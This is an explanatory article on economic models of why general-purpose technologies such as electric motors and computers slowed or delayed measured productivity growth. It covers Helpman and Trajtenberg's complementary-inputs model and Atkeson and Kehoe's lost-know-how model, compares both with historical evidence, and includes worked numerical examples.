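# Models of why a general-purpose technology can slow measured productivity growth before raising it

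## The puzzle: new technology without faster productivity growth

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. The steam engine, the electric motor and the computer are the usual examples. Economists expect such technologies to raise output per worker, but the gains have tended to come late. American factories first ran machines on electric motors around 1883, but productivity growth in manufacturing did not pick up strongly until after the First World War. Commercial computers date from the 1950s, but productivity growth fell in the 1970s. Since the 1990s, economists have built formal models of how a useful technology can leave productivity growth unchanged for decades or lower it for a time.

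*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg 1992) defines a general-purpose technology by three features. The first is pervasiveness, meaning that the technology performs a generic function that much of the economy needs. That function was continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and the electric motor, and it is binary logic for semiconductors. Binary logic now performs tasks that few people thought of as computing before the integrated circuit, such as controlling the mix of fuel and air in a car engine. The second feature is that the technology keeps getting better and cheaper over a long period, as memory chips did when the price of a kilobit fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent some fifteen years later. The third is what the paper calls innovational complementarities. Progress in the technology makes research in the sectors that use it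 more productive, and inventions in those sectors make it more worthwhile to improve the technology.

Inventors of a general-purpose technology and inventors of its applications benefit from each other's work, which they neither pay for nor control. Because of these complementarities, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that arm's-length markets will deliver innovation "too little, too late".

The number of technologies that qualify as general-purpose depends on judgment. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that a similar four-part definition by Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw includes the waterwheel, railways, lasers and even the factory system, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions. Models of the productivity lag rely mostly on electricity and computers, and two cases are little basis for a general law.

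### Measuring productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise simply because each worker has more machinery. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured capital and labour do not explain, and economists find its growth, the Solow residual, by subtraction. The formula, as Hornstein and Krusell (1996), in *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?*, give it, is

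Δlog TFP = Δlog Y − α Δlog K − (1 − α) Δlog L

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income, and Δlog is approximately a growth rate. It assumes constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output) and competitive markets, so that an input's share of income measures how much output responds to it.

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns 30% of income. Labour productivity then grows by about 2%. TFP grows by 3 − (0.3 × 4) − (0.7 × 1) = 1.1%, and the other 0.9 points of labour productivity growth come from extra capital per hour. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, any error in measuring output or capital affects it.

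The standard growth model uses the same ingredients: Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where A is technology. A multiplies the output of every plant, old or new, and economists call such technology disembodied. As Atkeson and Kehoe (2001) point out in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, faster technical change in this model raises measured productivity growth immediately. Suppose α is again 0.3 and the growth of A rises from 1% to 2% a year. On the old balanced growth path (the state in which output, capital and technology grow at constant rates), labour productivity grew at 1/0.7, or 1.4% a year. If capital per hour at first keeps growing at its old pace, labour productivity growth jumps to 2.4% in the first year and then drifts up towards 2/0.7, or 2.9%, as investment responds.

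An actual economy can depart from this in three ways that are easy to confuse. Growth can fall below its old rate before it rises (a slowdown), it can stay at its old rate before it rises (a delay), or recorded growth can differ from true growth (mismeasurement). The invented figures below are for an economy that grew at 2% a year until it acquired a technology that could raise growth to 3%.

| Growth of output per hour, % a year | Before | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
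|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Slowdown | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Delay | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mismeasurement (recorded growth; true growth is as in "No lag") | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If output per hour starts at 100, after the first decade it reaches about 134 with no lag, 122 with a delay and 110 with a slowdown. Under mismeasurement it also reaches 134, but statisticians record 122. The recorded figures for that decade are therefore the same under mismeasurement as under a delay, although workers would be a good deal richer under mismeasurement.

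The models predict different effects. Helpman and Trajtenberg's model predicts a slowdown because workers leave production to develop complementary inputs, which are the components, skills and procedures that make a technology profitable to use. Atkeson and Kehoe's model predicts mainly a delay. In Hornstein and Krusell's model, productivity growth slows while people learn to use new equipment, and it is also mismeasured because some improvements in the quality of output go unrecorded.

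### Electricity in American factories

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes a typical factory of the 1880s, in which a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal line shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts ran from the line shafts to shorter countershafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

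Manufacturers first replaced the engine with a motor and kept the rest of the system. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. In the 1890s some new plants adopted group drive, in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. A few manufacturers used it before 1900, but it did not become the main method until after the First World War.

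Cheaper power was a minor benefit. Devine puts fuel or purchased electricity at between 0.5% and 3% of the total cost of a unit of output, so the typical coal saving from group drive, 20 to 25%, was worth less than 1% of costs. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. Machines no longer had to line up with shafts, so managers could place them in the order in which the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could run where belts had been, the light was better, and machines kept a steadier speed. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The reports were made to engineering societies, whose members favoured motors, and the true average may well have been lower, but even a fraction of that gain would have far exceeded the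 saving in coal.

Several obstacles slowed the adoption of unit drive. It often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive for the same machines. Toolmakers had to redesign their products around motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range. Power supply was another obstacle. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and utilities became the main supplier only over the next ten years. But David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the old plants. Buildings and machinery designed for water and steam still worked, and it did not pay to scrap them. Firms got the full benefit of electricity when they built new factories, which they did in large numbers in the 1920s.

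Atkeson and Kehoe summarise the productivity record with three trends, leaving out the Depression and the Second World War. Output per hour in US manufacturing grew 1.6% a year in 1869–99, 2.6% in 1899–1929 and 3.3% in 1949–69. Growth rises gently across these long periods, but figures by decade look rather different. The table below uses the horsepower counts and productivity indexes that Devine compiled in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

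| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Growth of output per hour over the preceding ten years, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 2.4 |
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4 |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1 |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6 |

So the 2.6% average for 1899–1929 combines twenty years of roughly 1.2% with ten years of 5.6%. David and Wright find the same pattern in manufacturing TFP, which grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year in 1919–29, with 13 of 14 major industry groups speeding up. The breadth of the surge suggests a common cause rather than luck in a few industries. In the terms above, electrification was mostly a delay. It was also a mild slowdown relative to the 1880s, though a single decade is a weak baseline.

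The length of the lag depends on the starting year. Atkeson and Kehoe count 50 years from 1869, when factories had no electric motors, until electricity supplied half of factory power. Electricity's share rose from 5% to 50% in only 20 years, from 1899 to 1919.

Electrification may not explain all of the productivity surge of the 1920s either. The First World War and the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to the general price level, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that expensive labour pushed employers to hire more carefully, keep workers longer and reorganise jobs, and that this happened largely independently of electric power. If they are right, a model that attributes the whole surge to electrification overstates its effect.

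### Computers and the slowdown of the 1970s

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998) quotes the preceding sentence, in which Solow observed that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had been accompanied everywhere by slower productivity growth, "not by a step up".

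Hornstein and Krusell's figures for the US private sector show what Solow had in mind. Labour productivity grew 1.9% a year in 1954–73, fell 0.2% a year in 1973–79, and grew 1.1% a year in 1979–93. Over the same periods, TFP growth went from 1.3% to −0.6% and then to 0.7%. The fall in labour productivity should be treated with some caution because they divide output by full-time-equivalent employees rather than by hours. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*, which covers nonfarm business, labour productivity growth dropped from 2.8% a year in 1947–73 to 1.2% in 1973–79 but stayed positive.

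It is unclear whether computers contributed to the slowdown. The slowdown hit all 19 industrial countries in Hornstein and Krusell's international comparison, which counts against purely American causes such as regulation or the dip in US research spending. The 1973 oil shock fits the timing and the international spread, but energy was a small share of costs, and when oil became cheaper in the 1980s, TFP growth did not recover by nearly as much as it had fallen. Hornstein and Krusell judge that the usual explanations together account for at most half of the slowdown. Technology could explain some of the rest, but the gap does not prove that it does.

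Mismeasured output in services explains the incomplete recovery of productivity growth after 1979 better than it explains the original drop. It is hard to say what a bank or a hospital produces, and sectors with hard-to-measure output (construction, trade, finance and other services) grew from 48% of US private output in 1954 to about two-thirds by the early 1990s. Their recorded TFP fell by 0.5% a year over the period. Forty years of technological regress in services is not believable, so statisticians surely missed some output. But between 1954–73 and 1973–79, TFP growth in the hard-to-measure sectors slipped only from −0.4% to −0.7% a year, while in farming, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities, where output is easier to measure, it fell from 2.2% to −0.6%. After 1979, TFP growth in those easier-to-measure sectors recovered almost completely, to 2.0%.

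Triplett's first candidate explanation is that there were too few computers to matter. They made up about 2% or less of the physical capital stock, and in the growth-accounting studies Triplett reviews they added around 0.2 percentage points a year to output growth. This explains why computers did not raise growth much, but not why growth fell.

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David offered the electric motor as a precedent. Four decades after the first central power station opened, American factories had electrified only slightly more than half of their mechanical power, and the productivity gains were just beginning. David suggested that computers might be at the same stage. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) restated the case as a "regime transition", in which firms need new plant, skills, forms of organisation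 and regulation before the technology raises productivity, and waste some investment on approaches that fail. David also expected the transition to make mismeasurement worse, since new goods appear faster than statisticians can adapt.

Triplett rejects the analogy because of prices. Computing power became more than two thousand times cheaper in about 45 years, whereas the price of electricity began to fall only in its fourth decade. Mills with cheap water power therefore kept it, and electricity went first into new uses, while computers replaced the old calculating machines almost at once. This is a good argument against assuming that computers must spread as slowly as motors did. It has less force against the rest of David's account, because reorganising a firm can be expensive even when hardware is cheap. Triplett says that when software is upgraded, the time users spend relearning their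 work costs far more than the upgrade.

Later figures partly supported David's argument. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, growth in output per hour rose from 1.5% a year in 1990–95 to 2.5% in 1995–2000 and 3.0% in 2000–05, then fell to 1.7% in 2005–08.

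## Moving workers into complementary inputs: Helpman and Trajtenberg's model

In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1994), Helpman and Trajtenberg attribute the productivity lag to the work of making a new technology usable. An electric motor does little for a factory until someone designs machine tools to go with it, and a computer does little without software. People developing these complementary inputs, or components, are not producing goods, so Helpman and Trajtenberg predict that output and productivity will grow slowly or even fall before they rise. The paper became a chapter of a book that Helpman edited in 1998.

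Suppose a more productive technology arrives in an economy that runs on an old one, and the old components do not work with it. Inventors foresee that the new technology will eventually replace the old one, so they hire workers to develop components for it, expecting to earn patent profits later. Producers of final goods keep using the old technology until the new one has enough components to be worth using. They then switch, and the old components lose their market. Productivity rises as inventors add more components, until another technology arrives and the cycle starts again.

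### When producers switch

In the usual form of the model, a producer who uses technology number i makes

Y = λ^i × (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + xₙ^α)^(1/α)

where x₁ to xₙ are the quantities of the n_i components available for that technology. Each technology is λ times as productive as the one before, with λ greater than 1. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily one component can replace another. Near 1 they are almost interchangeable, and a wider range of them adds little.

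One worker makes one unit of any component. If N production workers divide their time equally among the n_i components, each x equals N/n_i, and the formula becomes

Y = λ^i × n_i^((1−α)/α) × N

Output per production worker therefore depends on the quality of the technology and on the number of components. Component makers charge the same markup over wages whichever technology they serve, so producers choose the technology with the higher output per production worker. The two are equal when λ^i × n_i^((1−α)/α) = λ^(i−1) × n_(i−1)^((1−α)/α), which rearranges to

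n_i / n_(i−1) = λ^(−α/(1−α))

With λ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the ratio is 1/1.5, so the new technology needs two thirds as many components as the old one. The table shows an economy whose old technology has 90 components and a quality of 1.

| Components for the new technology | Output per production worker if producers used it | Technology they actually use | Actual output per production worker |
|---|---|---|---|
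| 0 | 0 | Old | 90 |
| 30 | 45 | Old | 90 |
| 60 | 90 | Either | 90 |
| 90 | 135 | New | 135 |
| 120 | 180 | New | 180 |

All of the productivity gain comes from the components that come after the switch. The first 60 components bring no visible benefit, and productivity does not jump at the switch.

The threshold falls sharply as α rises. With λ still at 1.5, the new technology needs nine tenths as many components if α is 0.2, but only a fifth as many if α is 0.8. The threshold is also lower for a better technology, falling to one third when α is 0.5 and λ is 3. The wait is therefore longest for a technology that is only slightly better than its predecessor and needs many components that cannot substitute for each other.

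### Output, wages and profits

In the first phase, the output of final goods falls by the fraction of production workers who leave to develop components. Labour productivity also falls, because the developers' hours still count but their work adds nothing to current output. Part of this fall arises because the accounts omit the assets the developers are creating. If statisticians valued the development work at its wage cost and added it to output, a share α of the fall would disappear, or half of it in the example.

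Component makers set their price at 1/α times the wage, so the real wage equals α times output per production worker. The real wage stays flat in the first phase and rises in the second. The old component makers sell less in the first phase, so their profits fall. Since wages are flat, labour's share of income rises.

Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013), in *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*, simplify the model by assuming that a single component is enough to make a new technology usable. In the first phase, z of the L workers do research, and output is A(L − z)^α. When one of them finds the component, all the researchers return to production and output rises to γAL^α, where γ is the factor by which productivity increases. Workers do research only if the expected reward matches the wage in production, so z depends on the chance of success and the value of a successful patent.

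In the simplified model, by contrast, the wage rises as output falls, because production has diminishing returns to labour and each remaining production worker is worth more after some have left. Profits also fall, and the owner of the existing component now risks losing the market altogether, so the model predicts that share prices fall when the new technology arrives. For example, at a discount rate of 5%, a patent that earns 10 a year is worth 200 if it lasts for ever but only 100 if it has a 5% chance each year of becoming worthless.

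### No lag in years

Helpman and Trajtenberg simulated the model over a wide range of parameter values and analysed the results statistically, because they could not work out algebraically how each parameter affects the path. They did not fit the model to the history of electricity or computers. They suggest that the productivity record for electrification, and perhaps for computers, may support the two-phase pattern, but they compare only the shape of the pattern, not its length in years.

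In the simplified model, if z researchers each succeed at a rate of η a year, the first phase lasts 1/(ηz) years on average. (Aghion and colleagues write λ for η.) The second phase lasts 1/μ years on average, where μ is the yearly rate at which new technologies arrive. Suppose that ηz is 0.05, μ is 1/30 and γ is 1.5. The economy then spends an average of 20 years in the first phase and 30 in the second, and its average growth rate is ln(1.5)/50, or 0.8% a year. Doubling η would cut the first phase to 10 years if the number of researchers stayed the same. Nobody has measured η for the electric motor or the computer, so the 20 years are an assumption, not a prediction.

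Aghion and Howitt (2009), in *The Economics of Growth*, calculate a lag in years from a different mechanism, in which faster innovation makes existing capital obsolete and firms scrap it sooner. If growth is 2% and 4% of capital becomes obsolete each year, a 10% rise in the rate of innovation first lowers growth to 1.8%. Growth takes about two decades to return to 2%, and output takes more than half a century to catch up with its old path. These figures don't measure how long it takes to develop components.

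### Many sectors and skilled wages

In the basic model, every producer switches at the same moment. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) let sectors adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption sets off its own two-phase cycle, and a spell of sustained growth follows the last one. They also simulate different orders of adoption to compare their effects on welfare, and use the early history of the transistor to examine what distinguishes early adopters from late ones.

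Aghion and Howitt point out that real economies have tended to slow down after a new technology arrived, whereas the one-sector model implies that they shrink. Having many sectors makes the model more realistic here. If some sectors find their components earlier than others, their gains can offset losses in the rest, and total output may keep growing. But this also weakens the model's prediction of a slump, because if adoption is spread evenly over several decades, the slump in each sector may be too small a part of the economy to show up in national figures.

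The 1994 paper also extends the model to skilled and unskilled workers. In Aghion and colleagues' simplified version, skilled workers can do research or production, and unskilled workers can only do production. When a technology arrives, inventors compete for skilled workers. If skilled workers are scarce enough that all of them go into research, their wage rises above the unskilled wage, and the gap closes when they return to production in the second phase. If skilled workers are plentiful, some stay in production alongside the unskilled, and everyone earns the same wage.

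Aghion and Howitt find support for this in American wages. The skill premium, the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, fell in the later years of electrification and rose from 1978, when productivity growth was low. However, the premium did not shrink when productivity growth revived in the late 1990s. The model predicts a decline, so something besides the development of components was probably raising the demand for skill.

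### A slump too early and too small

The model's timing does not fit the historical slowdowns well. Workers start to leave production as soon as the new technology arrives, so the loss of output should be largest at the beginning. Yet manufacturing productivity grew faster in the 1880s, when factories installed their first electric motors, than in any of the next three decades, and firms had been buying computers for about twenty years before productivity growth dropped.

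The size of the slump is also a problem for the model. US spending on research and development was between 2 and 3% of GDP in the 1970s and 1980s. If firms had moved everyone doing this research out of production at once, output would have fallen by about 2 or 3%. But Bureau of Labor Statistics figures put output per hour in 1979 about 9% below where it would have been if it had kept growing at its 1947–73 rate. Formal research could therefore explain at most a third of the gap.

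This argument is strong against a large fall in output but weaker against a slowdown in growth. In the table above, output per production worker stays at 90 throughout the first phase, however few people develop components. Growth stops in the model because nobody improves the old technology any more. That assumption is doubtful, because steam turbines were still improving while factories were installing electric motors, and the cheap electricity the turbines generated helped the motors spread.

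Aghion and Howitt (1998), in *On the Macroeconomic Effects of Major Technological Change*, answer these difficulties with a model in which firms learn from earlier adopters. A sector first waits, then experiments with the technology, and finally uses it. Few firms can work out how to use it on their own, so most wait until they have seen it succeed at similar firms. At first there are hardly any examples to copy, so the technology spreads slowly and national output barely changes. As examples accumulate, many sectors begin to experiment at about the same time, and adoption follows an S-shaped curve. The slowdown and a rise in wage inequality come in the steep part of that curve. Experiments also occupy managers, engineers and machine operators in ordinary firms, so they can involve far more people than research laboratories do.

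The slump depends on how much of the economy experiments at the same time. Suppose that after 25 years a tenth of the economy uses the technology and produces 20% more with it, and that firms lose 10% of their output while they experiment. If half of the economy experiments at once, total output is 3% below its old path (a gain of 2% minus a loss of 5%). If only a tenth experiments at once, output is 1% above that path.

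Electrification fits this account fairly well. Manufacturing productivity grew slowly from 1899 to 1919, the same decades in which electric motors came to supply over half of factory power. Computers fit it less well. They were still a tiny part of the capital stock in the 1990s, so it is hard to believe that half of the economy was experimenting with them in 1973.

### Is a slowdown inevitable?

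Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2018), reject the idea that every general-purpose technology must cause a slowdown. They define such technologies by technological characteristics, such as a wide range of uses and a lack of close substitutes, and deliberately leave effects on growth out of the definition, so whether a slowdown follows is an empirical question.

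They argue that economists built the early models, including Helpman and Trajtenberg's, to produce a slowdown followed by a surge, since that was the puzzle of the 1980s. Some of the assumptions behind the result are plainly false. One is that only one general-purpose technology is in use at a time, so the whole economy follows its ups and downs. Another is that everyone recognises the technology when it arrives and can predict its value over its entire life. A third is that components compete with each other, although many, such as robots and assembly lines, are more useful together. The early models also differ on timing, with the slump immediate in one of Helpman and Trajtenberg's chapters and delayed in the other.

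Bekar and colleagues also list railways, iron steamships, lasers and biotechnology as technologies that had no clear slowdown followed by a surge. Lasers caused little disruption in shops, hospitals and observatories because they suited the existing equipment and organisations. The switching condition allows for this case. If two thirds of the old components in the worked example had also worked with the new technology, producers would have switched on the first day and there would have been no first phase. Helpman and Trajtenberg's slump is therefore best understood as a prediction about technologies that make most existing components useless, a description that fits the electric motor better than the laser.

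Bekar and colleagues favour an alternative model that Carlaw and Lipsey published in 2011. In this model, several general-purpose technologies coexist at different stages of development, and nobody can foresee how useful they will become. In repeated simulations, the arrival of a technology had no consistent relation to a slowdown or an acceleration in growth, because the effects of different technologies usually cancelled out. These effects showed up in total output when several technologies developed in step or when one was unusually powerful, as electricity probably was.

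This model is more realistic but harder to test, because a slowdown, a surge or neither would be compatible with it. The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found a slowdown and a surge for both electricity and information technology, although Bekar and colleagues call that paper's dates for the electrical era, 1894 to 1930, arbitrary. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) found only modest productivity gains from electricity.

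## Giving up old know-how: Atkeson and Kehoe's model of electrification

In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, producers delay adopting a new technology because they are good at using the old one. The new technology works from the first day, unlike in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, where producers wait because it lacks components. A plant gets better at running its own design over the years, and that knowledge is lost when the owner closes the plant to build a better one. While new designs are only slightly better than old ones, most owners keep their existing plants, so faster technical change takes decades to raise productivity growth. The equations and numbers below come from the 2001 paper. Atkeson and Kehoe (2007), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, add that the transition is this slow only if people know a great deal about the old technology before it begins.

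### How a plant gains and loses knowledge

Each plant has one manager and produces

y = z × A^(1−ν) × F(k, l)^ν

where k is capital, l is labour, and F has constant returns to scale. Every plant shares the productivity term z, while A belongs to the individual plant. The parameter ν lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much output rises when a manager gets more capital and labour to run. At ν = 0.85, doubling both raises output by 80%, so it does not pay to concentrate all production in the best plant.

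A manager who wants to open a plant first spends a year preparing it. The plant then starts with A equal to τ, the frontier blueprint, which is the best plant design available at the time. From then on A changes by a random percentage each year. Young plants tend to improve quickly, and older ones improve less or fall behind. Each year the owner decides whether to continue, and the value of a plant of age s is

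V(A, s) = max{0, d(A) − w + expected discounted value of the plant next year}

where d(A) is revenue minus the cost of capital and labour, and w is the manager's pay. The zero is the value of closing, which destroys A for good. Managers are fixed in number and can always leave to start a new plant, so better blueprints push up their pay. Old plants close when they can no longer afford a manager.

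Atkeson and Kehoe illustrate this with two plants that open in 1860 with the same blueprint. One has bad luck and closes in 1863, and its manager opens a new plant with the 1864 blueprint. The other learns quickly and stays open until 1890, still using its 1860 design even though better ones exist.

### Inferring knowledge from plant size

Nobody can observe A directly, so Atkeson and Kehoe infer it from employment. Leaving capital aside, an extra worker adds ν × z × (A/l)^(1−ν) to a plant's output. All plants pay the same wage and hire until the output an extra worker adds equals that wage, so A/l must be the same at every plant. A plant with twice the A therefore has twice the workers and twice the output. Learning makes a plant bigger, but its output per worker, z × (A/l)^(1−ν), remains equal to that of other plants.

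American plant data fit this pattern. Plants that open in a given year employ a growing share of manufacturing workers for about 20 years. Yet Bartelsman and Dhrymes (1998) found no systematic relation between a plant's average productivity and its age or size, and Jensen, McGuckin and Stiroh (2001) found that surviving plants of all ages have similar labour productivity after their first five to ten years.

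Plants may also grow for reasons other than know-how. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2016), in *The Slow Growth of New Plants*, examined roughly 9,000 observations of US plants making ten standardised products, such as concrete, cardboard boxes and ice, for which they could measure physical output. New plants were about 2% more efficient than plants at least 15 years old. But at the same price, a new plant would have sold only 41% as much as an old one, and a plant 10 to 14 years old would have sold 68% as much.

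The similar efficiency of old and new plants is consistent with Atkeson and Kehoe's model, but the demand gap is a problem for it. The gap suggests that old plants are large because of their customers, and a firm can keep its customers when it rebuilds a factory. Foster and colleagues found that new plants start with stronger demand if their owner already runs others. Plant size is the model's main evidence for how much owners give up by switching, so the model exaggerates that loss if much of A consists of customers.

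### The transition after 1869

Atkeson and Kehoe chose the random learning process to match employment, job creation and job destruction by plant age in a 1988 panel of US manufacturing plants. The fit is reasonable, though the model has somewhat too much turnover, with job creation and job destruction each equal to 9.9% of employment a year, against 8.3% and 8.4% in the data. They took the value of 0.85 for ν from earlier research on production functions. Capital's share of output is 18.4%.

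The simulated economy begins on a balanced growth path, with output per hour growing by 1.6% a year. In 1869 people learn that frontier blueprints will permanently improve faster, by enough to raise growth to 3.3% in the long run.

| | Model | US manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour, 1869–99, % a year | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Growth of output per hour, 1899–1929, % a year | 2.4 | 2.6 |
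| Growth of output per hour, 1949–69, % a year | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Years from 1869 until the new technology reaches 50% | 45 | 50 |
| Years for the new technology to go from 5% to 50% | 19 | 20 |

Growth in the model reaches its new rate by 1940. The model produces a delay rather than a slowdown, but the delay still causes a large loss of output. At the model's growth rates, output per hour in 1929 is 3.3 times its 1869 level. It would have been 2.6 times that level if growth had stayed at 1.6%, and 7 times if growth had jumped to 3.3% at once.

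The delay comes from the stock of built-up knowledge, which Atkeson and Kehoe measure as (Ā/τ)^(1−ν), where Ā is the average A of existing plants. In the old economy this measure is 2.21, which means that an average plant makes 2.21 times as much as a brand-new one would with the same capital and labour. In the new economy it is 1.24, because blueprints improve so fast that plants close before they have learned as much. The old economy therefore has 78% more built-up knowledge (2.21/1.24 = 1.78), and it has to give up this excess during the transition.

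To raise the growth of output per hour from 1.6% to 3.3% a year, TFP growth has to rise from about 1.30% to 2.65% a year, compounded continuously. By a rough calculation, the extra 1.35% a year takes 43 years to make up for a 78% loss. In the long run, productivity therefore ends up about where it would have been if no knowledge had been lost but the faster growth had started 43 years later.

Atkeson and Kehoe then changed one assumption at a time.

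| Experiment | Growth before → long-run growth, % a year | Growth in the first 30 years, % a year | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.6 → 3.3 | 1.6 | 45 |
| Plants start with only as much knowledge as in the new economy | 1.6 → 3.3 | 3.2 | 27 |
| Technology improves in all plants, old and new | 1.6 → 3.3 | 3.2 | 25 |
| ν = 0.9 | 1.6 → 3.3 | 1.6 | 57 |
| Fast growth before the transition | 3.3 → 5.0 | 4.1 | 14 |

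The second and third experiments show that the delay requires both a large stock of old knowledge and embodied technology (technology that requires new plants). If either is missing, growth speeds up almost immediately. In the third experiment, the 25 years are just the time new plants normally take to replace old ones, and nobody has to wait for a new plant to benefit from the technology.

In the fourth experiment, raising ν from 0.85 to 0.9 increases the excess of old knowledge from 78% to 110%, and the model's growth in 1899–1929 is only 1.8%, compared with the actual 2.6%. Atkeson and Kehoe have reasons for choosing 0.85, but the model's close match with history depends on a parameter that economists do not know precisely.

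The match is also less impressive than the first table suggests. Atkeson and Kehoe took both the 1.6% and the 3.3% from the data, so the last row of growth rates was bound to match. The thirty years without acceleration and the middle figure of 2.4% were not guaranteed in this way. But the model produces a smooth rise and misses the sudden jump of the 1920s.

### Were the factories of 1869 that old?

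Atkeson and Kehoe use data on plants from 1988 to infer how fast factories learned more than a century earlier. The model then implies ages and sizes for the plants of 1869 that are hard to believe. In the old economy a new technology takes 68 years to reach half of output, so half of manufacturing output in 1869 would have come from plants built before about 1801, when the United States had hardly any factories. Since a plant's size is proportional to A, a knowledge ratio of 2.21 means that the average plant was about 200 times as large as a new one (2.21^(1/0.15)). In the new economy it is about four times as large.

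Census records of lumber and flour mills show a much younger industry. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) links these mills across the censuses of 1850 to 1880. Only 2% of the mills active in 1880 had existed in 1850, and mills opened since the previous census earned 82% of revenue in 1870. These figures somewhat overstate turnover because a mill counts as a survivor only if its record is found in the next census. Mills were also less durable than big textile factories. But the gap between these figures and the model is too wide for unmatched records to explain.

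In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, a new technology takes 68 years to reach 50% diffusion in the old economy, 45 in the transition and 25 in the new economy. They defend the 68 years by comparing it with steam power, which took 60 to 70 years to supply half of factory power if it began to spread between 1800 and 1810. As evidence that diffusion sped up, they cite Frank Lynn's 1966 study of 20 major innovations, which found that technologies spread three times as fast after the Second World War as before the First.

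But steam could spread slowly even though mills closed quickly. In Hornbeck and colleagues' account, small new mills kept choosing water because steam engines had high fixed costs. Those that survived and grew had already paid for dams and wheels, which they did not want to scrap. In the researchers' simulations, steam reaches 30% of mills in 1854 if switching costs nothing and in 1877 if switching is impossible. Sunk investment in water power makes up 93% of the estimated cost of switching, so lost know-how can account for at most 7%.

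That result may not carry over to electricity. A steam engine turned the same shafts as a water wheel, so millers had little to relearn, whereas unit drive changed the layout of the whole factory. But the mills do show that a technology can take many decades to spread even when owners of old plants aren't delaying the switch to preserve their expertise. Atkeson and Kehoe cannot use the slow spread of steam as evidence that built-up knowledge delayed adoption unless they rule out the explanation for the mills.

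### Did electricity need new factories?

To compare the model with history, Atkeson and Kehoe treat every plant built from 1869 onwards as electric and every older plant as running on steam or water. If the faster improvement in blueprints had started with the first factory motors in 1883, the model would reach the halfway point in 1928, about ten years too late. The time from 5% to 50% adoption depends less on the starting date, and the model matches the historical record well on this measure. However, the model's adoption figure is the share of output from new plants, while the historical figure is the share of horsepower from electric motors.

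Old factories could also install motors. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Better-run mills may have electrified first, so Damron compared the change in each mill after it electrified with the change in mills that did not. Mills that electrified raised both output and productivity without having to close and start again, which plants in the model must do. The state's reports show whether a mill used electricity but not how it arranged its motors, so the largest gains may still have required new buildings.

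Damron found other reasons for delay. Steam-powered mills were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones, which suggests that sunk investment mattered. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made electrification more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres.

The supply of cheap power may explain much of the national delay. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compared industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, in counties near to and far from early hydroelectric plants. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, energy-intensive industries were already gaining in productivity by 1900. By 1920, proximity to hydropower had raised labour productivity in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use by about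 10% relative to one at the 25th percentile. When they compared industries without using the differences between counties, they too found long lags.

This is good evidence against the idea that every factory needed decades to learn to use electricity. It is weaker evidence against embodied technology, since county totals combine old and new plants, and the early gains could have come from factories built near the dams.

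The model also exaggerates the need to close old plants because it fixes the total number of managers, so every new plant takes a manager from an existing one. Atkeson and Kehoe justify this assumption with figures for 1904–47, when the number of US manufacturing plants grew by only 0.5% a year and output per plant by nearly 3%. But in a growing industry, owners can build electric plants while the old ones keep running. In North Carolina, for example, many cotton mills were new because the industry was moving south.

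### Why computers should have been faster

In the last experiment in the table, Atkeson and Kehoe apply the model to computers. Manufacturing productivity was already growing by 3.3% a year before the computer era, so plants had relatively little old knowledge to lose. If growth then rose towards 5%, the new technology would account for half of output after 14 years, and growth would average 4.1% over the first three decades. The 2007 article's condition about old knowledge likewise implies that electrification is a poor guide to later technologies if they replace methods that firms have had less time to master.

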